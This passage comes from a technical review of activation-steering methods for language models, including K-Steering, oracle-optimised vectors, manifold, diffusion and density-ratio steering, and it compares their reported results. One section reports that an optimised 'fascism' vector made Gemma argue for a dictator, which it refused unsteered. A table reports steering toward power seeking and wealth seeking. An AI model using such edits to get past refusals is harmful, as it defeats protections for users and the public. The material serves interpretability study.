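Oozeer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions suited to an expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise answer. DebateMix has 978 questions that a debater could argue in ten styles, such as building an analogy or appealing to precedent. The model to be steered answers in a style named in its instructions, and that style labels the activation at the last token of the answer.

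The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units each:

$$f(x) = W_3\,\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3,$$

where x is the activation, f(x) holds one raw score per label, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Differentiating the score of label k gives

$$\nabla f_k(x) = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2\,w_k.$$

Here w_k is the row of W₃ for that label, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit active at x and a 0 for each inactive one. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off. A small step is therefore the same as a linear probe's step, with weights that depend on which units are active.

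To steer toward a set of wanted labels T and away from a set of unwanted labels A, K-Steering lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T} f_k(x) + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A} f_k(x)$$

by taking the gradient step described earlier, which comes from work on latent-space attacks. The repeated version computes a new gradient after each step and can shrink the step size as it goes.

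Three features of this design could lead to exploited directions:

- The classifier learns only from the last token of each answer, but K-Steering applies it at every token. Each training answer also has a single label, so an activation that scores highly for two tones is unlike anything in the training data.
- The loss uses raw scores, so the gradient can follow a function added equally to every label's score, the problem described for image classifiers. Such a function cancels when the loss has both wanted and unwanted labels, but not when it has only wanted ones, as in the main experiments.
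- Raw scores have no upper limit, so the push doesn't weaken once the classifier is nearly certain. The gradient of a log-probability would shrink toward zero.

The loss is also an average over all tokens in the text. The classifier scores each token separately, so averaging only divides each token's gradient by the number of tokens. At the same step size, each token in a 200-token text moves a twentieth as far as one in a 10-token text.

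Other methods follow the gradient of a network that predicts a reward. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) does this at the language model's last layer, using a network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each. That network has about 34 million weights, compared with 1.1 million for K-Steering's classifier on activations of the same size. Little computation remains after the last layer to counteract the steering, but the gradient can still favour words that the reward network scores too highly.

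### Reversing an unwanted label

K-Steering removes a style in a single step. It computes the gradient v of the unwanted label's score and reflects the activation a across the plane perpendicular to v:

$$a' = a - 2\,\frac{a\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

Subtracting the projection twice reverses the component along v, so a value of 3 becomes −3, whereas subtracting it once would only remove the component. The activation keeps its length, and there is no step size to tune. However, the formula reverses the component whatever its sign, so it turns an activation that already points away from the unwanted label toward that label.

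Oozeer and colleagues compared the reflection with removing the mean-difference direction in Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the unwanted style was gone and how strongly the text had changed, and incoherent text scored zero. The reflection scored higher on six of the ten debate styles. On the tones, it tied once and scored lower on the rest. The gap was at most 0.04 except on the expert tone, where the reflection scored 0.43 and the mean-difference method scored 0.70. The reflection reverses a component of the activations, while the mean-difference method only removed one, so the reflection's gains on debate styles may come from the reversal rather than from the classifier's gradient.

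### From the steered layer to the written text

The reported advantage of K-Steering is smaller when the measure is less closely related to the classifier. In an early blog post, Luke Marks, one of the method's developers, scored steered activations with a second classifier, which he trained on separate activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.2 3B and never used to steer. He applied each method's step to 300 new activations from that layer and recorded the second classifier's probabilities. K-Steering scored between 0.96 and 1.0 for seven of the eight pairs of tones in his table. Across all eight pairs, mean-difference vectors scored 0.24 to 0.43, and unsteered activations scored 0.06 to 0.14.

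No later layer had processed the steered activations, so these scores contain no information about the text. The two classifiers also learned the same task from similar data, and changes that fool one classifier often fool another. The scores are hard to interpret because Marks describes them as the mean probability of the two target tones, which can't exceed 0.5 if a classifier's probabilities add up to 1. The table may instead report sums, and then one tone could account for nearly all of a score of 0.99. Marks noticed that one tone sometimes vanished when he steered toward three.

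His sample replies vary in how well they match the target style. Steered toward casual and concise and away from expert, Llama casually described the heart as "a pretty amazing organ". When Qwen2-1.5B was steered toward a casual tone on a question about mental health, its reply no longer had a numbered list but still read like a leaflet.

For a stricter comparison, Oozeer and colleagues placed the second classifier at the model's final layer, so the steered activation had to pass through the remaining layers first. They reported the gain over the unsteered model, averaged over all combinations of labels. For each method and combination, they used the largest step that kept the text coherent according to GPT-4o-mini. Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, they didn't equalise side effects across methods.

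They also had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly the written replies showed the target styles. For each model and number of labels, they did this only for the combination on which the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. The table shows the results for two target labels, with judge ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and model | Classifier gain, K-Steering | Classifier gain, mean difference | Judge, K-Steering | Judge, mean difference |
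|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| ToneBank, Llama | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ToneBank, Mistral | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DebateMix, OLMo | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| DebateMix, Llama | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

For Llama's tones, the large gap in the blog post shrinks in the paper to 0.17 against 0.12 at the final layer and 0.24 against 0.23 in the text. Part of the drop comes from the change of scale, because the paper reports gains and its mean for two labels cannot exceed 0.5. The paper states that K-Steering beat the other methods for every model and number of labels, apart from one tie. Its table contradicts this for Mistral with two tones, where the mean difference method gained 0.12 and K-Steering gained 0.09.

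Even the final-layer classifier can respond to a push that doesn't change the model's words. Each layer only adds to the activation, so unless a later layer cancels the push, the final activation still contains it and the classifier can detect it directly.

The judge's ratings are the better evidence because they are based on the text itself. The classifier favoured K-Steering in all 15 cases, while the judge favoured it in 10 and the mean difference in five. If the two methods were equally good, the judge would favour K-Steering in at least 10 of 15 cases about 15% of the time. The judge favoured K-Steering in eight of the ten cases with one or two target labels, but in only two of the five with three labels, although the method is designed to control several attributes at once.

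The ratings were also low, averaging 0.30 for K-Steering and 0.26 for the mean difference over the 15 cases. The judge's instructions defined 0.5 as "somewhat present, but not in a salient way". The comparison doesn't include ratings for unsteered text, so it doesn't show how much either method raised the ratings.

K-Steering did not appear to harm general knowledge. On 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, steered accuracy matched unsteered accuracy to three decimal places, at 0.579 for OLMo and 0.573 for Llama. Mean-difference steering lowered Llama's accuracy to between 0.528 and 0.555. An exact match, averaged over many combinations of tones, could also mean the steering was too weak to affect these answers. Each prompt contained three worked examples, and a longer prompt weakens the steering on every token.

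### Step size, repetition and depth

Oozeer and colleagues studied repeated steps in Llama 3.2 3B by steering it toward evidence-based arguments and away from straw-man ones. With step sizes of 1 or less, the judge's score kept improving over the ten steps they tried. With step sizes between 1 and 3, the score peaked within a few steps, and the best results came from two steps of size 2.6 or 3.0. With larger steps, the text soon became incoherent and the score fell to zero.

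Small steps are safer, probably because the computed gradient stays accurate over a short distance. A long step crosses many points where hidden units switch on or off, so the gradient at the start poorly predicts the score at the end. But following the gradient more accurately only helps if the classifier's score keeps tracking the style. Every gradient is also a combination of the 256 rows of W₁, so even repeated steps can only change the activations in directions that the first layer uses.

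The best step size also depended on the layer. For one pair of debate styles, it rose from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27. The best score, 0.86, came from layer 14, about halfway through the model.

When Oozeer and colleagues steered all the layers using a classifier trained only on layer 14, K-Steering had no advantage over steering with the mean difference. Across six pairs of debate styles, each method did better on two and they tied on two. Steering with the mean difference averaged 0.78 and K-Steering averaged 0.75. This test scored the text the model wrote and allowed both methods to steer strongly, so it measures their effect more fairly than the final-layer classifier does. Six pairs on one model are too few to rank the methods.

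### A retest by another group

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, ran K-Steering again as a baseline for their own method, which rotates activations toward mean-difference directions. They used ToneBank and three models, one of them the same Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o-mini rated the target tones in the replies from 0 to 10:

| Model | Target tones | Unsteered | Mean difference | K-Steering |
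|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 |

The mean difference did better than K-Steering in all nine rows, and K-Steering did worse than the unsteered model in five of them. On a second benchmark of personality traits such as humour and deception, K-Steering tied with the mean difference once and did worse in the other eight comparisons.

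Ghasemi and colleagues' setup differed from the original. Their classifier had 128 units per hidden layer instead of 256, trained for 5 epochs instead of 30, and learned from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the answer. They also searched step sizes only up to 32, whereas the original search went up to 1,024 and Marks had used about 50 for Llama. This lower limit may explain the Qwen results, where neither the tone nor the coherence of the text changed much.

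It doesn't explain the results for Llama 3.2 3B. With one target tone, K-Steering lowered coherence from 90.4 to 83.6 out of 100 and raised the tone rating by 0.79. The mean difference lowered coherence only to 87.7 and raised the rating by 1.95. K-Steering's push was strong enough to disturb the text, but it changed the tone less than the mean difference did. In one sample, K-Steering was supposed to make a reply about sustainable living cautious. Instead, the tips appeared under new headings and "incandescent" was misspelled. The judge rated the reply's caution at 3 out of 10, the same as the unsteered reply.

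Both groups were proposing their own method, so they had less reason to tune its rivals. The weaker classifier in the retest may also have given worse gradients. The retest still shows that K-Steering is sensitive to its setup, since these changes removed its advantage.

### Vectors optimised against an activation oracle

A much larger network can also supply the gradient. *Dreaming Vectors*, a 2026 blog post, takes it from an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 2 9B, the model to be steered. Starting from random noise, the experiment adjusted a vector v until the oracle gave a chosen answer, such as "bird" to the question of which animals the model was thinking about. The loss was

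$$\max\big(0,\ -\log p(\text{answer}) - 0.01\big) + 5\,\big(\|v\|-1\big)^2,$$

where p is the oracle's probability for that answer. The first term reaches zero when the probability passes 99%, and the second keeps the vector's length near 1. The author then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it to Gemma's activations at layer 21.

This is how one would build an adversarial example for the oracle, but some of the vectors steered Gemma as intended. Asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the bird vector, it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. With a vector for "fascism", it gave arguments for a dictator, which it had refused to do without steering.

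Many other attempts failed. The author estimated that most of the examples worked about 40% of the time but did not measure this, and the post shows selected results, usually with one test prompt each. A vector for "owl" never changed the list of animals. The vector that made the oracle answer that the user was a man produced a man's wedding outfit only when the author subtracted it. Another vector for the same answer also made the model reply in Dutch, because the loss does not constrain a vector's other effects.

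The author then searched for a bird vector that would make the oracle detect birds without affecting the model. To do this, he or she added a loss penalty on changes to the final layer's activations on neutral prompts. The oracle detected birds as confidently with the resulting vector as with the first, but the vector's mean squared effect on those activations was 1.5 instead of 52. At the same strength, the steered list contained a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times that strength, the text became incoherent but still contained no birds. All three runs showed this pattern, but the method did not work reliably for any other concept.

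The two bird vectors illustrate a meaningful direction and an exploited one for the same classifier and label. No one could have distinguished them by the oracle's confidence. Because the search for the second vector rewarded vectors with no effect, the result proves that such directions exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary gradient finds one.

The successes may mean that the oracle learned what Gemma's activations at layer 21 represent. Alternatively, the vector may have worked because the oracle is nearly the same network as Gemma, so a vector that makes one write "bird" could make the other write it too. The author thinks the second explanation is unlikely, because the oracle receives the vector at layer 1, where concepts look very different than they do at layer 21. An oracle built from a different model would help settle this, but the author did not have one.

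Nearly all the optimised vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the mean-difference vector for the same concept. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the vectors were almost unrelated. Yet both kinds could steer the model, so a low cosine similarity with the mean difference is not enough reason to dismiss a gradient direction.

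### Directions that failed to make answers correct

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the study by Jan Kirin mentioned at the start, found that none of seven kinds of direction consistently increased how often the model answered correctly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. On a set of logic puzzles, a linear probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758.

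Kirin took the directions from earlier probes of the same model:

- a probe's weight vector;
- the same direction at a calibrated, larger size;
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers;
- the gradient of a probe's score;
- the outputs of three small networks trained in different ways to produce a useful push.

The probe's gradient did no better than a random direction.

The test of the gradient had only 18 scored results, and the tests of the weight vector and the mean difference had six tasks per setting. The best-documented test used a network trained by reinforcement learning, on 12 tasks with four answers each. The network's success rate was 0.479, compared with 0.458 for a random direction and 0.438 without steering. These rates would correspond to 23, 22 and 21 correct answers out of 48. The pushes were also small.

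Steering with the mean difference also failed, so the problem was not specific to classifier gradients. Correctness may be a harder target than tone, because it requires every step of the reasoning to work and not just a change of wording. On a second set of puzzles, the model's confidence in its words and basic facts about each question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. If a probe partly detects easy questions, its gradient points toward "easy question", and following it would not make a hard question easier.

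Kirin's best guess is that nothing in the model's training connects these directions to its success. To try to create that connection, a small set of added weights was trained so that adding a fixed direction was paired with correct answers and subtracting it with wrong ones. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

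## What the rest of the network does with a steered activation

A probe is trained only on the activations at one layer, but the later layers determine how a steering step changes the text. The step may have no effect on their output, or it may affect it through a pathway that ordinary text never uses. If the step is large enough, the model may stop producing sensible text.

### The part of a step that leaves natural activations

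Any steering step has one component that stays within the region of activations produced by real text and another that leaves it. The probe's training examples all lie inside this region, so they constrain its gradient only along the first component. If the region were a flat subspace, two linear probes whose weights differed only at right angles to it would score real activations identically, up to a constant. The probes would be equally accurate but would steer in different directions.

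Each gradient descent update adds multiples of the training activations to the weights, so the weights keep their random starting values in any direction perpendicular to all those activations, unless a penalty shrinks them. The same is true of the first layer of a nonlinear probe such as K-Steering's, and that layer limits the directions the probe's gradient can take.

Real activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so in practice the constraint is weak rather than absent. Suppose that a coordinate carries no information about the label and has a standard deviation of σ. An engineer fits the best classifier for two Gaussian classes using 1,000 examples of each class and the correct variances. Chance differences between the class averages then give the useless coordinate a weight of typical size

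$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}}.$$

This weight is 0.02 for σ = 2 but 45 for σ = 0.001, more than either weight in the two-dimensional example. On real text, the coordinate changes the score by only about 45 × 0.001 = 0.045, so tests on held-out text would not reveal the problem. Yet a step along the gradient moves the activation further in this coordinate than in either useful one. The same kind of sensitivity off the data manifold made the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look noisy.

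### Predictive directions that later layers ignore

A direction can also lie within the natural region and predict the label without affecting the output. The clearest cases occur inside a transformer layer, in a small network called an MLP. The MLP computes a long hidden vector, then multiplies it by a matrix to shrink it to the size of the activation. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions in which changing the hidden vector doesn't affect anything later. A probe trained on the hidden vector could be accurate using only those directions, and following its gradient would then change the probe's score but not the model's output.

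By contrast, every later component at a given position reads from the activation after a whole layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for directions after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that have no effect on any later component, and found none. A direction at that point is unused only in the sense that later layers may respond to it without changing the property that the probe detects.

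### Activating an idle pathway

Makelov and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a change to the activation has the expected effect on the output but for a misleading reason. They used subspace patching, which runs a model on text B while copying one component of its activation from text A:

$$h' = h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\,v,$$

where v is a direction of length 1. If the output changes as though the model had read text A, researchers usually conclude that v carries the information that distinguishes the two texts.

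A small network shows how this conclusion can fail. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. The first hidden value tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, just as it would if the input were 5. This happens because the patch uses the difference between the inputs' first values to change the second value, which affects the output. The patched vector is shorter than the natural one for an input of 5, so checking its length would not flag it as unusual.

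Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, record in layers 7 and 8 which name is repeated, and that other heads read this record from layer 9 onward. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but had seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained one direction in the MLP's hidden vector, and another in the full activation after layer 8, to make the model choose the wrong name when patched. They then measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed on new sentences. Above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

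| What the patch copied | MLP hidden vector | Full activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

For the full activation, "later components" means the three heads known to use the record. The trained direction kept nearly all its effect when the part these heads cannot read was removed. In the MLP, removing the unreadable part eliminated most of the trained direction's effect, and copying the whole hidden vector had a small opposite effect. Training could find a direction with an even larger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a large effect is not evidence that the MLP had learned the information.

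They also took the gradient of the reading heads' attention to the two names and patched the full activation along it, which removed 111.5% of the preference. Because this gradient came from later components of the model rather than from a separate classifier, it could not point toward information those components don't use.

Steering can activate an idle pathway more easily than patching can. Patching activates it only if the two texts differ along the unreadable half of the direction, while steering adds a push whether or not they differ. If the text then changes as the label describes, the direction is meaningful, but this doesn't show that the model normally controls the property that way.

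### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the idea that such results are illusions. They showed that even a legitimate direction fails when its unreadable part is removed. In the small network, the third hidden value carries the signal, so patching along (0, 0, 1) should be legitimate. But part of that direction is unreadable, because raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Patching along only the readable part, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so removing the unreadable part eliminates 80% of a genuine effect.

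Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answers to factual questions by training a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained and tested on one pair may have been fitted only to produce that answer.

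The first objection shows that the removal test isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't explain why copying the MLP's whole hidden vector failed to move the answer toward the wrong name when one direction within that vector removed almost half the preference. As for the 4.2%, Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it seldom changes the chosen name. The objection to the factual experiment is stronger because that experiment had no held-out facts.

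A theorem in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) clarifies what it means when part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If that held exactly for GPT-2's MLP, the rest of the hidden vector would have an effect of −8 − 46.7 = −54.7%, nearly cancelling the trained direction. Makelov and colleagues had noted this interpretation but considered it unlikely that so many layers would contain parts that cancel.

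Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most such excesses to the way researchers train the direction. They patched the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In a film-review task, directions trained to make the new answer as likely as possible had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect across six small models. In a larger test on fourteen models, directions trained to match the effect of changing the input came close to it. An ordinary probe is less prone to this problem because its training never rewards an effect on the output, but for the same reason its training doesn't favour directions that the output depends on.

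### Why strong steering degrades text

The text usually gets worse as steering gets stronger. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute this to activations leaving the region that the later layers learned to process. In their account, a step of strength m along a fixed direction has two effects. It moves the activation toward the target in proportion to m, and it reduces the "validity" of the activation, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliably later layers can process it. They model validity as

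$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p},$$

where m₀ is the strength at which the path comes closest to the natural region, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it then drops. These three constants take different values for positive and negative m. The log-odds of the target property are then

$$(\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b,$$

where α measures how well the direction matches the property, and β and b are constants. The model's general competence has no term in αm, so it depends on m only through D(m).

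With α = 1, β = b = m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, the log-odds rise from 0.47 at a strength of 0.5 to a peak of 1 at a strength of 2, where validity has fallen to one half. They then fall to 0.38 at a strength of 10. Steering harder can therefore weaken the property it was meant to strengthen, even if the direction is correct.

Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using several kinds of steering vector and small changes to the weights. The fits explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but the formula for the property has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves. The researchers never measured how far the activations were from the natural region. They also measured competence narrowly, as the total probability that the model gives to two reference answers, one with the property and one without it. A fluent answer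 worded differently would count as a loss of competence.

SPLIT, a method based on the validity account, trains a steering vector to favour the answer with the property while keeping both reference answers likely. The tests of SPLIT did measure the target behaviour in free text, along with fluency and instruction-following, each scored by a language model. In Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.85 out of 2 for the target concept on a set of ten concepts, compared with 1.70 for the best other trained vectors and 1.16 for the mean difference. Combined scores for concept, fluency and instruction-following were 1.65, 1.56 and 1.06 respectively. SPLIT's training passes through the later layers, so it can learn which changes affect the text. That could explain its success whether or not the validity account is right.

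### Moving a steered activation back

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* takes a more direct approach. In it, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from ordinary web text, which makes it the equivalent for activations of an image generator's prior. They use it to correct steered activations as follows:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
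2. Rescale each coordinate to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over natural activations.
3. Mix the result with an equal amount of Gaussian noise.
4. Remove the noise in about 20 steps with the diffusion model, and undo the rescaling.

The noise hides fine details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of real activations. To check how much this procedure disturbs an activation that needs no correction, the researchers applied it to unsteered activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's next-token prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they instead used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features.

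Luo and colleagues then steered with 500 directions from the sparse autoencoder and with vectors for three personality traits, at a range of strengths, and had a language model score the text for the target behaviour and fluency. In both tests, the correction made the concept stronger at the same level of fluency. In one example, text steered toward scientific testing repeated the phrase "the determination of the method", while the corrected version produced a readable sentence about official testing methods. In a separate test with a smaller Llama model, better-trained diffusion models also gave better control of sentiment.

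These results are good evidence that leaving the natural region causes some of the damage from steering. However, none of the vectors came from a classifier's gradient. The diffusion model for Llama 3.1 8B also takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model itself, because it has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token.

### Following a curve

Steering in a straight line may push an activation out of the region where natural activations lie, because that region is curved. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve forms a loop. They then moved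 the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line between the same endpoints.

Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far each path strayed from it:

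| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backward, searching for activations that would produce natural outputs at every point along a path. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. Together, the two experiments show that the shape of the natural region affects the output.

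These figures measure how natural the intermediate outputs are. Both paths end at the same activation, so the figures don't show which method achieves the target more reliably. Manifold steering also needs a concept with several values in a known order. With only two labels, such as friendly and curt, the smoothest curve through the two averages is a straight line, so manifold steering reduces to the mean difference.

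Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) also measured the probability of the target answer in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. Their method learns its paths from differences between the model's output distributions and doesn't need the order of the values. On the same four tasks, it gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better of two baselines did. Its paths were more natural than the baselines' for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. Even on these simple questions, then, a method can be better at reaching the target without producing more natural paths.

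*Curveball Steering* extends curved paths to behaviours with two labels. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) use polynomial kernel PCA to compress activations into a few coordinates that depend on products of the original numbers. They shift the compressed activation along the mean difference between the classes and convert it back, so a straight step in the compressed space becomes a curved one in the original space. They also add back whatever the compression lost from the original activation. This preserves other information about the text, but it also means the result may fall outside the natural region.

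On artificial data with adjustable curvature, the method strayed less than a straight push when curvature was high. The target behaviour was also measured in two small language models. The first four rows below give the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer showing the behaviour, in percentage points. The remaining rows give the increase in a language model's rating of free text, out of 100.

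| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
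| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than the straight push in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In the eight free-text comparisons, it did better in three, worse in four and tied in one. Raval and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal side effects, and they gave no fluency scores for this comparison. The strengths may also not have been well matched, because the straight push barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers but strongly affected its free text.

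### Steering by the ratio of two densities

Another group of methods models where each class of activations lies, instead of training a classifier to separate them. If p₊ is the density of activations with the property and p₋ the density of those without it, the steering direction at an activation x is

$$\nabla \log p_+(x) - \nabla \log p_-(x).$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the gradient of a perfect classifier's log-odds. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ, it is Σ⁻¹Δμ. The density view therefore has the same ideal direction as an ordinary classifier, but estimates it from examples in a different way.

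A simple way to estimate a density is to place a small Gaussian of variance b around every example and add them up. The steering direction then becomes

$$\frac{1}{b}\big(m_+(x) - m_-(x)\big),$$

where m₊(x) and m₋(x) are averages of the examples in each class, with more weight on those near x. This is a difference between averages of real activations, so it has no random component in directions where the examples do not vary. As b grows, all examples get equal weight and the direction becomes the mean difference. For Gaussian classes with many examples, it is exactly the direction w_λ with λ = b, because widening each example has the same effect as adding noise to a probe's training data.

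The gradient of the estimated density ratio doesn't pull the activation back toward those that natural text produces. In an image generator, the prior provides this pull by adding ∇log p(x) to the classifier's gradient. Here, the gradient of each log density pulls toward the data, but subtracting one from the other largely cancels that pull. Repeated steps can therefore still move the activation away from those natural text produces, especially where both densities are low and the ratio estimate is unreliable.

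Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, built a related method, COBRAS, that averages directions toward examples with the property and subtracts those toward examples without it. It keeps the length of the activation fixed. It also weakens or switches off steering when a prompt is far from the examples used to find the direction. They measured the target behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B with separate tests for truthfulness and toxicity, and measured perplexity in the toxicity test:

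| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.1% | 97.6% | 43.0% | 0.218 | 18.6 |
| Mean difference | 68.1% | 92.6% | 61.0% | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| ODESteer, an earlier density-ratio method | 67.3% | 95.1% | 62.5% | 0.124 | 19.8 |
| COBRAS | 82.8% | 84.9% | 68.1% | 0.107 | 20.1 |

COBRAS had the best combined score and the lowest toxicity, but its answers were the least informative. It also kept accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics close to that of the unsteered model. Most of that protection appears to come from a switch that turns steering off when the prompt doesn't resemble the training examples. When Dalili and colleagues added a similar switch to the mean difference and two other methods, all of them kept these abilities, but their combined truthfulness scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The switch checks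 the prompt before steering begins, so it doesn't test whether the steered activation is natural.

### A natural activation can still have the wrong property

Correcting a steered activation can remove useful changes as well as harmful ones. For Gaussian activations, the effect of the procedure used by Luo and colleagues has an exact formula. If natural activations have a standard deviation of σ in some direction, in the rescaled units where the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, a perfect diffusion model keeps a fraction

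$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

of any push in that direction. It keeps 10% for σ = 0.1, 71% for σ = 1 and 95% for σ = 3.

The probe that associates friendliness with customer service might also have a quirk in its gradient. If "customer service" varies widely in real text (σ = 3) and the quirk's direction varies little (σ = 0.1), the correction removes most of the quirk but almost none of the customer service. The reply may then read fluently and sound like a help desk without being any friendlier. If the model sets its tone through a direction that varies little in real text, the correction also removes most of the push that would have made the reply friendlier. The diffusion model learned from unlabelled text, so it has no information about which changes make a reply friendlier.

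The other methods would keep the false association too. The average of the friendly examples encodes customer service, so a curve through the class averages leads toward customer service. The ratio p₊/p₋ is also higher for customer-service activations, however accurately a method estimates it. The switch in COBRAS would not prevent the problem, because a prompt from a customer-service chat closely resembles the training examples and would receive the full push. None of these studies tested a direction with a known false association, so the size of the problem in real models is unknown.

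## How to test whether a gradient direction is meaningful

None of the methods for computing or correcting a steering direction rules out a false association, so an engineer has to test each direction. Tests 1, 6 and 7 below use only activations and classifiers. They can expose a quirk of one probe but can't show that the direction changes the model's text. The other four tests examine what the model writes.

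### Start with a positive control

A failed test is informative only if the set-up could have produced a pass. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes to predict which candidate answer Qwen3.5-4B would name as it reasoned through artificial puzzles. They then steered the model by adding a vector 0.4 times as long as the activation, along the gradient of a probe's preference for a different candidate. As a check, they also added the vector where the model gives its final answer, which changed none of 400 answers. They had decided in advance that the experiment would be uninterpretable if this check failed, so they drew no conclusion about the gradient.

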